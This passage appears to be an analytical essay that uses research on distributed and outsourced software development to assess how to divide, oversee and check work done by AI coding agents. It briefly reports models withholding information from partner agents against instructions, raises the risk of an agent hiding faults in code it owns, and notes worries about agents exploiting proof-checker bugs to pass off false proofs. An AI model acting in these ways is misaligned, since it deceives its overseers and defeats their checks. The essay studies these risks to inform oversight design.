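When problems recurred, Du and colleagues let agents propose rules for their own team, such as requiring someone to review a changed interface before anyone merges it. They then assigned a new product to agents with no memory of the earlier work. These agents met 25 percent of the requirements without the rules, 35 percent when they could read them, and 41 percent when software also enforced them. Since written rules helped even without enforcement, Lucent's developers, who seldom recorded their agreements, might have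 benefited from writing them down.

Another approach is to plan the work so that agents need to communicate less. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that agents working at the same time should never edit the same parts of the code, and that an agent changing an interface should merge its work before the agents that use that interface. This is close to Parnas's advice and has the same weakness, which is that someone must know beforehand which parts of the code each task will change.

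### Newer models

Better models have narrowed the gap. In May, CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 56 percent of the tasks as a single agent and on 51 percent as two equal agents with a shared version control system. A team of two in which one agent led and combined the parts reached 61 percent. In June, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) gave the single agent's rate as 48 percent, slightly below the May figure for two equal agents. It is therefore unclear whether two equal agents still do worse than one, but the team with a leader was ahead in both reports.

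The leader's team depended on shared notes. When the researchers removed its task list, successes fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48, and without its scratchpad they fell to 15 of 46. Most remaining failures happened when the code was joined. In 87 percent of them, the combined program was too broken for any test to run. Almost a third of the equal pairs handed in identical code because each agent had copied the other's changes until only one feature was left.

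*TeamBench* (2026) likewise found that teams help when a single agent struggles and do harm when it already performs well. It makes sense for an overseer to start with one agent and use a team only for work that is too large for it.

General ability doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated with its partner in all 50 trials without being told to. One of Google's stronger models never did, while some small models did nearly every time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that several widely used models withheld information from partners, even though they lost nothing by sharing it and had been instructed to maximise the group's revenue. These models understood the task, so clearer messages alone would not have helped.

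### The delays that remain

Agents avoid some of the causes of delay at Lucent and IBM. They have no time zones, so they do not face the 8.2-hour wait for a reply. They also do not have to work out whom to ask, because a leader's plan can list who is responsible for each module, and software can look up who depends on it.

AI agents still have trouble keeping an accurate picture of each other's work. CooperBench's agents failed at this even with instant messaging and no distance between them. Speed can make the problem worse, because an agent may write a lot of code based on an outdated assumption before a warning reaches it. Starting a new session without notes also creates a problem like staff turnover, because the agent has no more information about the team's agreements than a newly hired programmer.

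Agents will probably wait longest for answers from people. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to write part of the billing program and has one question for the bank. If the bank replies in 1.7 hours, the median for IBM colleagues in the same time zone, more than 90 percent of the elapsed time is waiting. A company in a hurry will be tempted to let its agents guess or settle the question among themselves.

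Amplification rules out the second of these, because the copies of the model never talk to each other and every answer goes through the overseer. Her job is then like that of the leader in CooperBench's teams. The leader typically kept working for two minutes after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had worked in total. A human overseer would take far longer. If she lets the agents talk to save time, they may make agreements that she never sees. With contracts like those of Xue and colleagues, she would at least have a short list of agreements to read, whereas CooperBench's agents often filled their messages with repeated status reports.

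She can also ask the agents to collect their questions and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answers. For the billing program, they could lay out the invoices while the bank looks up the fee for merged accounts. But this helps only when the agents know they have something to ask.

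## Defects and rework in distributed projects

Dividing work among sites can delay a product and also leave faults in it, such as the bank's double fee for cancelled payments. Researchers who counted such faults found little harm when the sites belonged to one company, but their results were less reassuring when a vendor divided client work among its sites.

### Failures in Windows Vista

A few thousand Microsoft developers worked on Windows Vista, in 59 buildings on three continents. Most were in the United States, chiefly in Redmond, or in Hyderabad, India. No outside vendor wrote any part of Vista, so this was distributed development rather than outsourcing. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) examined more than 3,000 of Vista's binaries (files of machine code). They counted the failures recorded for each binary in the six months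 after release.

They classified each binary by the smallest area that produced at least 75 percent of its commits (sets of changes that developers add to the shared code). A binary with 80 percent of its commits from one building counted as that building's work, even if the rest came from India. If 60 percent came from Redmond and 40 percent from Hyderabad, it counted as the work of several continents. Thresholds of 60, 90 and 100 percent gave similar results.

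Distributed binaries had 9.2 percent more failures than the others. They also tended to have more developers, and when Bird and colleagues allowed for this, the difference fell to 4.6 percent, narrowly missing statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). The number of developers predicted failures much better. Adding it to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 2 percent to 33 percent.

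The difference did not grow steadily with distance either. The table compares each group with binaries from a single building, which made up 68 percent of the total.

| Smallest area with 75% of commits | Share of binaries | Difference in failures | Difference after allowing for number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings sharing a cafeteria | 2.3% | +15.1% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| One campus | 17% | +16.3% | +3.9% |
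| Neighbouring campuses | 5.6% | +12.6% | +6.3% |
| One continent | 0.2% | +2.6% (not significant) | +8.3% (not significant) |
| Several continents | 5.9% | −5.1% | −3.9% (not significant) |

Adjusting for the number of developers can hide some of the effect of distance, as it may have done at Lucent. That matters less here because the difference was small even before adjustment, with about 109 failures in a distributed binary for every 100 in a single-site one.

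Microsoft's managers might have kept the difficult parts in one place, which would have made distributed work look better than it was. Bird and colleagues checked this by comparing the binaries' size, complexity, dependencies, test coverage and change history. None was more than weakly related to how distributed a binary was.

The Vista study's method would still miss the harm done when modules written at different sites don't fit together. Suppose Microsoft had written the billing program, with a team in one Redmond building writing the module that collects transactions and a team in one Hyderabad building writing the module that calculates fees. The study would have counted each module as single-site work, and the double fee as a failure of a single-site module. The Vista results are good evidence that people at different sites can work on the same part of a program, but much weaker evidence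 that parts written separately at different sites will fit together, which is what an overseer who divides a task needs to know.

### One owner and one set of tools

Bird and colleagues asked managers and experienced developers how Microsoft had limited the effects of distance. All of Microsoft's sites used the same tools to store code, build the software and track defects, whereas Lucent's two sites each used their own system to track changes. Microsoft's developers also combined their code a little at a time, so conflicts appeared early.

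One developer was clearly in charge of each piece of code from design through maintenance. On average, a single engineer made 49 percent of the commits to a binary. Every site worked to the same milestones and release date, and engineers in different countries often reported directly to the same manager.

Early in the project, Microsoft also sent some engineers and executives from Redmond to Hyderabad. Many had worked for the company for over ten years, and most were originally from India, so they knew the people and customs at both sites. Developers held conference calls across time zones and took turns working the inconvenient hours. They had little reason to compete with other sites, because pay scales were equivalent and nobody expected Microsoft to close a site because another had outperformed it.

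These practices make sense, but Bird and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the practices caused the good results. The whole project followed them, so there was nothing to compare it with. Bird and colleagues also had no reason to expect the same results from an outsourced project. A bank can give a vendor access to its tools, but would find it harder to put the vendor's programmers under its own managers or to promise them it will never change supplier.

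Posnett and colleagues later suggested that the kinds of files in the Vista study had biased its result. Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on Microsoft's Office 2010 in *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?* (2013). They found statistically significant differences between distributed and single-site software, but considered them too small to concern companies. Bird and Nagappan took part in this recheck, so it was not fully independent, though they published a result that at first seemed to contradict their own Vista result.

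How work is divided among departments may affect defects more than the distance between developers does. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to use eight measures of the organisation behind each of 3,404 Windows Vista binaries to predict which were prone to failure. The measures included how many engineers had changed a binary, how many of them had since left Microsoft, and the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made more than 75 percent of the edits. If that manager was near the top of the company, no single team was in charge of the binary.

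Of the binaries flagged as failure-prone using the organisational measures, 86.2 percent were failure-prone, and these predictions found 84 percent of all failure-prone binaries. Predictions from the amount of change to the code were less precise, at 78.6 percent, and found 79.9 percent of the failure-prone binaries. Predictions from test coverage were nearly as precise as those from the organisational measures, at 83.8 percent, but found only 54.4 percent.

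This does not prove that a confused organisation causes failures. Two of the eight measures count engineers and edits, and both would be high for any difficult part of the system, however well Microsoft had organised the work. The finding is still consistent with the small effect of distance, because Microsoft's departments spanned its sites. Engineers in Hyderabad and Redmond could belong to the same team, while two people in neighbouring buildings might have different managers and priorities.

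### Motorola and open-source software

Bird and colleagues also cite figures from Motorola, which developed a trial version of a third-generation mobile phone system in six cities. Two bodies of code from Arlington Heights, in the United States, had 0.8 and 1.3 defects per thousand lines. The rate was 0.7 in Beijing, 0.5 in both Bangalore and Adelaide, 0.2 in Tokyo and 0.1 in Singapore. Weighted by the amount of code, the average was about 1.1 for the American code and 0.4 for the rest.

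We can't conclude that distance improved the code, because all the sites belonged to the same distributed project and the Americans may have written its hardest parts. The project as a whole had fewer defects than the industry average, so distributing it did no obvious damage. Motorola's engineers gave most of the credit to liaisons between sites. They ranked giving each site a whole component for its entire life second, and planning for time and distance third.

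Open-source projects often have contributors who have never shared an office. In the web browser Firefox, more than a third of the components received major contributions from developers on different continents. In *Who?*, Bird and Nagappan (2012) found no more defects in Firefox's highly distributed components than in the others. They also studied the programming tool Eclipse, but it is a poorer test of open collaboration because IBM made 96 percent of its commits and about half came from one laboratory in Ottawa.

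In *Global Software Development in the FreeBSD Project*, Spinellis (2006) examined 33,392 files from the FreeBSD operating system and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the number of developers who had changed a file and the share of its changes that fixed a reported problem. Bird and colleagues cite this as a result about geographic distance, but the calculation did not account for how far apart the developers were. Spinellis did use distance when he studied output, and found that modules with more widely scattered developers grew almost as fast as the others.

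Spinellis acknowledges that he had no comparison group of developers working in one office. FreeBSD's developers were also mostly volunteers who had won the approval of their peers and chose their own tasks. A bank that needs its billing program by March cannot rely on someone volunteering to write the part that handles merged accounts.

### A vendor with two centres

The results were less encouraging at a software services company with more than 19,000 employees. Ramasubbu and Balan (2007), in *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance*, studied 42 of its projects, each divided between a centre in India and one in the United States. North American clients had outsourced business software to the company, which owned both centres. The study can therefore show what happened when the company divided its own work more evenly, but not whether the clients would have done better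 to write the software themselves.

Ramasubbu and Balan measured how evenly the effort was divided:

dispersion = 100² − (percent of effort at one centre)² − (percent at the other)²

A project entirely at one centre would score 0, a 90–10 split scores 1,800, and a 50–50 split scores 5,000. The average project scored 4,221, close to a 70–30 split, and no project was entirely at one centre.

They measured productivity in function points per hour of work. Function points measure how much a program does for its users. With other factors held constant, productivity was about 1 percent lower for each 1 percent rise in dispersion. By this estimate, moving from an 80–20 split to 70–30 would lower productivity by 24 percent, and moving from there to an even split would lower the remaining productivity by another 16 percent.

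They measured quality by counting the problems customers reported during acceptance tests and trials. Dispersion had no statistically significant direct effect on this measure. But *Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance* (Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues, 2008) reported that a 1 percent rise in dispersion went with 0.7 percent lower productivity and 1.5 percent lower quality. It seems to cover the same 42 projects, since the descriptions of the company and the ranges of dispersion scores match. If the quality estimate is right, moving from a 70–30 split to an even one would mean about 30 percent more problems in a program of the same size.

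The two analyses defined quality differently. The later one measured it as the size of the software divided by the number of problems, including those reported under warranty. The earlier one also modeled productivity and quality as affecting each other, so it could treat some of the harm to quality as an indirect result of lower productivity. With only 42 projects, these choices can change the result. The loss of productivity is more convincing because both analyses found it.

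Ramasubbu and Balan, one of whom had observed the projects in person, give two explanations for the loss. One centre might hear about a customer's change or a new schedule before the other. Planners also lacked full control over the work at both centres, so it was unclear who could decide. Cultural differences probably played little part, since the company recruited most of the staff for both centres in India and some members of each team travelled to the United States for the project. In every project, the centres also shared responsibility for many of the program's functions, whereas Microsoft put one developer in charge of each piece of code.

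Projects that spent more of their time on reviews were more productive, and those that spent more on testing and correcting errors delivered software with fewer problems. Ramasubbu and colleagues found that quality was also higher where teams spent more time working out why problems occurred. Both papers describe this extra effort as a way to reduce the effects of dispersion. In their statistical models, however, dividing the work lowers productivity by the same percentage however much effort a project puts into quality. The extra effort can make up for the loss, but these results are not evidence that it removes the cause.

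### Counting the rework

A count of delivered defects leaves out the mistakes that a vendor corrects before delivery, so a delivered program can have few faults even if the vendor wrote much of it twice. *The role of software processes and communication in offshore software development* (Gopal, Mukhopadhyay and Krishnan, 2002) usefully treats rework as a separate measure of performance in Indian projects, alongside effort and elapsed time.

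Ramasubbu and colleagues give a detailed account of the hours in one of the 42 projects. It took 13,628 hours, with 31 percent of the work at one centre and 69 percent at the other. Adding the hours recorded as rework to those spent fixing errors found in tests gives these totals:

| Phase | Total hours | Rework and error fixing | Share of phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1,320 | 120 | 9% |
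| Design | 2,080 | 20 | 1% |
| Coding | 3,088 | 300 | 10% |
| Testing individual parts | 921 | 232 | 25% |
| Testing the parts together | 708 | 96 | 14% |
| Acceptance testing | 801 | 216 | 27% |

Together these corrections took 984 hours, or 7 percent of the project. Reviews and code inspections took 1,375 hours, so the vendor spent more time looking for mistakes than correcting them. Even after the earlier checks, more than a quarter of its work during acceptance testing went into corrections.

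The figures cover only the vendor's hours. A table like this would leave out the time that staff at the German bank spent inspecting a vendor's specification and finding gaps. One project also cannot show how much of the rework came from dividing it, because programmers in a single office misread requirements and have to rewrite code too.

### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because Bird and colleagues measured failures but not the hours of work behind each binary. Distributed teams at Microsoft might have reached nearly the same quality by working longer. That would fit Ramasubbu and Balan's estimate that more dispersed teams needed more time to reach a given quality, as well as the longer completion times at Lucent.

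The vendor's results could also reflect how its managers divided the projects. Suppose the vendor normally does 80 percent of a project in India. If a client keeps changing its requirements, the vendor may send more people to the United States to be near the client, which makes the split more even. The project will then have high dispersion, low productivity and many complaints, even if distance did no harm. Both analyses allowed for the size of the software and the effort spent on early planning, but not for how often the client changed its requirements.

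A similar choice could have made distributed work at Microsoft look better than it was. Managers may have chosen to distribute the parts they understood best, and counts of lines or dependencies would not show this. Bird and colleagues found only small differences in the features they measured, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

All these studies also leave out the projects that went worst, such as those that clients cancelled or took back halfway through. An independent agency chose the vendor's 42 projects at random for an audit, so the company couldn't present only its successes. But all 42 were complete, and the company had the highest rating on a widely used scale of software process discipline. Vista reached the market, and Firefox, Eclipse and FreeBSD lasted long enough to attract researchers. An ordinary company that divides its work will probably do worse than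 these figures suggest.

### Shared context and ownership in AI oversight

The distributed projects at Microsoft and Motorola that turned out well had shared context and clear ownership. The vendor's centres had less of both, and dividing work between them caused problems. The comparison is too loose to prove that these differences explain the results, but it should worry anyone who plans to oversee AI through isolated sub-tasks.

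Such a scheme deliberately gives up shared context. In amplification, a copy of the model answers its sub-question without talking to the other copies, whereas an engineer in Hyderabad could read the rest of Vista's code, ask a colleague in Redmond, and learn from their common manager that a plan had changed. The scheme also weakens ownership. The copy that produced a sub-answer has no responsibility for what happens when someone later changes another part. Only the overseer remains responsible for the whole task, and she is using the scheme because she cannot follow all of the task herself.

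For work like the billing program, an overseer could instead put one agent in charge of each module from design to repair. That agent would have access to the full specification, the other modules and a record of earlier decisions. Other agents could propose changes, but the owner would have to approve them. The overseer should probably keep the number of agents per module low. Vista's binaries failed more often when more people had worked on them, and CooperBench's teams succeeded less often as they grew, although difficult work may attract more people.

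To find out whether a way of dividing the work is effective, she should count the failures in the combined program and the hours spent on corrections, including her own. Scoring each module separately would miss faults like the double fee.

These studies did not measure the risk that a long-term owner will deliberately hide faults. They counted mistakes by people who, as far as anyone knew, were trying to write good software. An agent with full context and control of a module for a year would have far more opportunity to hide a fault than a copy that sees only one question. Microsoft could ask another engineer to read an owner's code, but an overseer whose agents are more capable than any available expert would have to ask another model or find a way to check code that she could not have written.

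## Checking software one did not write

Before the bank accepts the billing program, it can run tests, read the code, rely on a certificate of the vendor's working methods, compare the program with an independently written one, or redo some of the work itself. Each of these checks finds some faults and misses others. For a large program, the important measure is how many faults get past all of them.

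### Two hundred test cases

Running an acceptance test on a computer takes few resources, but somebody has to choose the cases and know the right answer to each. A program can also pass a respectable test and still contain faults. Knight and Leveson found this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), when they had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification.

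The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated cases, which Knight and Leveson considered realistic for software of this kind. They then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. But the programs still contained 45 faults that the acceptance test had missed. One programmer had typed *i* instead of *j*, so the program used the wrong coordinate for a point, which caused 1,297 failures in the million cases.

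If a fault causes failures on a share r of all inputs, the chance that t random tests expose it is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

For the mistyped letter, r is about 0.0013, so 200 tests had a 23 percent chance of exposing it. A 95 percent chance would have taken about 2,300 tests. By the same calculation, a second set of 200 cases would probably have caught only two or three of the 21 faulty programs, or about 12 percent. Tests do better on new code, which still contains the kind of obvious faults that the first 200 cases had already removed from these programs.

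Knight and Leveson could run a million test cases because they had a trusted program to supply the answers. The bank can use last year's invoices to check fees for ordinary months, but those invoices don't cover a tariff that starts in January. Its staff have to work out the fees under that tariff by hand, so they will test far fewer cases.

Even unlimited staff could not show by testing that a program is extremely reliable. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Failures are more tolerable in billing software than in aircraft software, but the same limit applies to any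 overseer who wants evidence from tests that a model never takes some rare, disastrous action.

### Reading the code

Someone reading the code can notice problems that no test covers, such as a missing rule for currency changes or code too tangled to change safely. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reported that peer reviews caught 31 to 93 percent of defects across studies, with a median of about 60 percent. Because the range is so wide, a client should measure how many defects its own reviewers catch before relying on the median.

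Reading also takes skilled people's time. Reviews and inspections took a tenth of the hours that Ramasubbu and colleagues listed for the Indian vendor's project. One of the experts Simula hired needed 60 hours to judge how maintainable four small systems were.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often readers reject AI-written code that has passed its tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source programs. Epoch AI explains that a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair. One set of tests then checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that whatever worked before still works.

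Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a program, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three of the benchmark's programs, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, which turned a 34 percent approval rate into a score of 50.

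Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some patches broke a project's conventions or were needlessly long. Others damaged unrelated code or failed to solve the problem despite passing the tests.

These results come from small repairs, where the human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, as human contributors normally do. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the objections. That seems right for objections about style, since a project's conventions are client-specific knowledge that an agent can read if someone writes them down. It is less clear that better instructions would fix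 patches that don't work.

Reviewers also make mistakes, or at least disagree. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, so a client who rejects everything a reviewer dislikes will pay for a lot of unnecessary rework.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may fail a different but equally good solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

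*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, used tests closer to a client's own. It consists of more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth a million dollars in all and ranging from a $50 repair to a $32,000 new feature. For the programming jobs, engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application as a user would, and experienced engineers verified each test three times. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests for 26.2 percent of the programming jobs in the public part of the benchmark. A patch that works only in isolation is less likely to pass tests like these, but they don't measure whether another programmer could alter the code, which is one of the things METR's maintainers looked for.

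### Certificates and benchmark scores

A client who cannot judge a program may try to judge the company that wrote it. The best-known certificate for software companies rates the maturity of their working methods from one to five, and clients can look up the rating for free. Anda and colleagues cite several studies in which more mature methods were associated with better quality and less effort, and one in which the main benefit of level five was more consistent results. They also note that the methods cost money, that very few companies reach level five, and that other researchers doubt whether the ratings measure actual performance.

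A certificate describes how a company usually works, so it can help a bank draw up a list of bidders, but it can't reveal a fault in the program the bank receives. None of the four companies that built Simula's system had a rating, but the client could still tell good systems from poor ones by examining them.

A benchmark score is the closest thing an AI model has to a certificate. METR's results show why an overseer should not take a score of 60 percent to mean that 60 percent of the model's work will be acceptable. The score is more useful for choosing between models, which METR does not dispute.

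### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If reading and testing both miss too much, the client can pay several teams to write the program separately, run all the versions and accept the answer that most of them give. This is called N-version programming. Nobody has to know the right answers in advance, and its advocates expected great gains in reliability. If three programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, any given pair fails together only once in a million runs.

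Knight and Leveson ran their million cases to test that assumption of independence. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make their results differ on a computer. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes one. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were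 surprisingly alike.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper drew modest conclusions. It covers one program of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method is useless.

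Their own counts show that it can help a good deal. Suppose a client picks three of the 27 programs at random. On average, two or more of the three fail together on about 37 cases in a million, while a single program fails on about 700, or 19 times as many. But if the failures had been independent, the figure for the three would have been about one in a million, so a client who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than thirty.

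Most clients used to buy only one version of a program, because three cost about three times as much. Language models have made extra versions cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that programmers have begun to experiment with the idea again. However, models may share even more mistakes than people do, since many of them learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question has four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An overseer who asks three leading models to write the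 fee calculation should therefore not treat their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at least one version must be wrong. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for part of its wing controls and disconnected the system if their results differed too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. Swedish railways turned the signals to red when their programs disagreed. If two versions disagree on an invoice, the bank could likewise hold it until a person has looked at it. This works well where there is a safe thing to do while someone investigates.

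The last resort is to do the work again, as the German bank's staff did when they built a technical version of their own to judge the vendor's. This costs about as much as the original job, so a client usually repeats only a sample. If five of a program's fifty parts are faulty and the bank rewrites ten at random, it has a 69 percent chance of picking at least one faulty part. If only one part is faulty, the chance is 20 percent. Sampling can show that a vendor is careless, but it is a poor way to find a single serious fault. An overseer may also be unable to do even one of the parts herself.

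### Fifty parts

A check that catches most faults can still leave a large program likely to contain one. Suppose a program has n parts, each part is faulty with probability p, and the checks catch a share d of the faults, which somebody then repairs. A given part is still faulty with probability p(1 − d), so

chance that every part is sound = (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With fifty parts and a 10 percent chance of a fault in each, the results are:

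| Share of faults caught | Faulty parts left, on average | Chance that every part is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2 | 13% |
| 80% | 1 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

A typical peer review, at 60 percent, would leave the client with roughly a one in eight chance of a sound program. Most programs in use contain faults and do their jobs anyway, so a bank may accept those odds. They are more worrying if a single fault could do serious harm.

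Combining checks helps as long as they miss different faults. If tests catch 80 percent of faults and reviewers catch 60 percent of those the tests miss, together they catch 92 percent, and the chance that the program is sound rises to 67 percent. But suppose 10 percent of faults are invisible to both, perhaps because the testers and reviewers read the same mistaken specification. If tests still catch 80 percent of all faults and reviewers 60 percent, together they catch about 87 percent, and the chance that the program is sound falls to 51 percent.

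The formula assumes that the parts go wrong independently. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil many parts at once, the faults are concentrated in fewer programs. A program is then more likely to be free of faults than the formula predicts, but a faulty program is likely to be much worse. The formula also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults.

More seriously, the formula leaves out faults between parts, such as the double fee for cancelled payments. Suppose the fifty parts have a hundred dependencies among them, and each dependency has a 1 percent chance of containing an undetected fault. The chance that all the dependencies are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Even if checkers find 95 percent of the faults inside the parts, the chance that the whole program is sound drops from 78 to 28 percent. The same calculation applies when an overseer divides a problem into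 fifty sub-questions and checks each answer separately.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

All of this would matter less if an overseer could always check work with far less effort than it takes to do it. Leike and colleagues built recursive reward modelling on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed that this holds in general in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), and Christiano replied in the comments.

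People often support the claim with examples from computer science, such as a round trip through a network, which is hard to find and easy to check. Wentworth objects that computer scientists put such problems in a class of their own because their solutions are easy to check, so it is no surprise that these examples fit the claim. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

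Christiano replied that the intuition comes from ordinary life, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. As for the counterexample, a client doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If the client can't tell whether a vendor's program will stop, the client can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

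Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He also argued that people choose to outsource the work that is easiest to check. If he is right, the record of outsourced software makes checking look easier than it would be for the tasks that matter most in AI oversight. Christiano granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but he thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation worthwhile.

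Much of the disagreement is about how good a check has to be. A check that catches 80 percent of faults is ample for deciding whether to rehire a vendor, since a careless one will soon be found out. But after the same check, a program with fifty parts is still more likely than not to contain a fault. Most of Christiano's examples resemble the vendor decision, while most of Wentworth's resemble the program.

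The software evidence supports each of them on his own point. Reviews took only a small part of the Indian vendor's hours, and METR's maintainers could judge a patch without writing one. In SWE-Lancer, models also had to choose among freelancers' proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice as the original manager 44.9 percent of the time and succeeded at 26.2 percent of the programming tasks. That comparison is weak, because a model can pick the right proposal from a short list by luck.

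Getting a program completely right, however, is difficult even for the person who wrote it. Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of 15.7 hours designing and writing their programs and 26.6 hours testing and debugging them. They knew their own code and had a carefully corrected specification, but 21 of the 27 programs still had faults. Some of the testing and debugging time went into repairs, but it would be hard to argue that checking was easier than writing.

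In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives a significant probability to successfully outsourcing most alignment research to AI, though he does not expect it to work in most cases. One suggestion in the discussion of his earlier post is that a client can require the vendor to supply a proof that the program does what it should, and refuse any program whose proof is too hard to check. The vendor then bears most of the effort of checking.

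### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

Mathematicians can already ask for such proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he wrote no conventional paper explaining the argument to human readers.

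No reader could inspect 17 million lines, and none had to. What a person must read is the statement that the proof establishes, which takes up two lines of Lean. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library. Several proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker took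 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another just under 28 minutes.

Lean's proof checkers are an example of N-version programming. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users had long run several checkers in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from the others. During 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs and found a number of them in Lean's official checker and the alternatives. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

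Lean's developers combined additional versions with proofs. With heavy supervision from Breitner, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software which turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the two versions follow the same method. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' tools. Knight and Leveson recommended something like this forty years earlier, when they urged software engineers to look for the ways in which versions fail together and design against them, as hardware engineers do.

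When the steps of a proof are checked this thoroughly, the remaining risk is mostly in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because whoever wrote it forgot that Lean counts zero as a natural number. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake at once. But the formal statement of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones.

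People can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader who saw Lean files beside a paper might have thought the code proved the main theorem.

A correct proof can also be hard to understand or build on. On 25 November, colleagues of Alpöge's at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, that passed the same kinds of checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives a draft explanation in ordinary mathematics, which already runs to 265 pages and still takes some of the central steps from the Lean code. METR's maintainers would recognise the difference between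 work that passes every check and work they would want to maintain.

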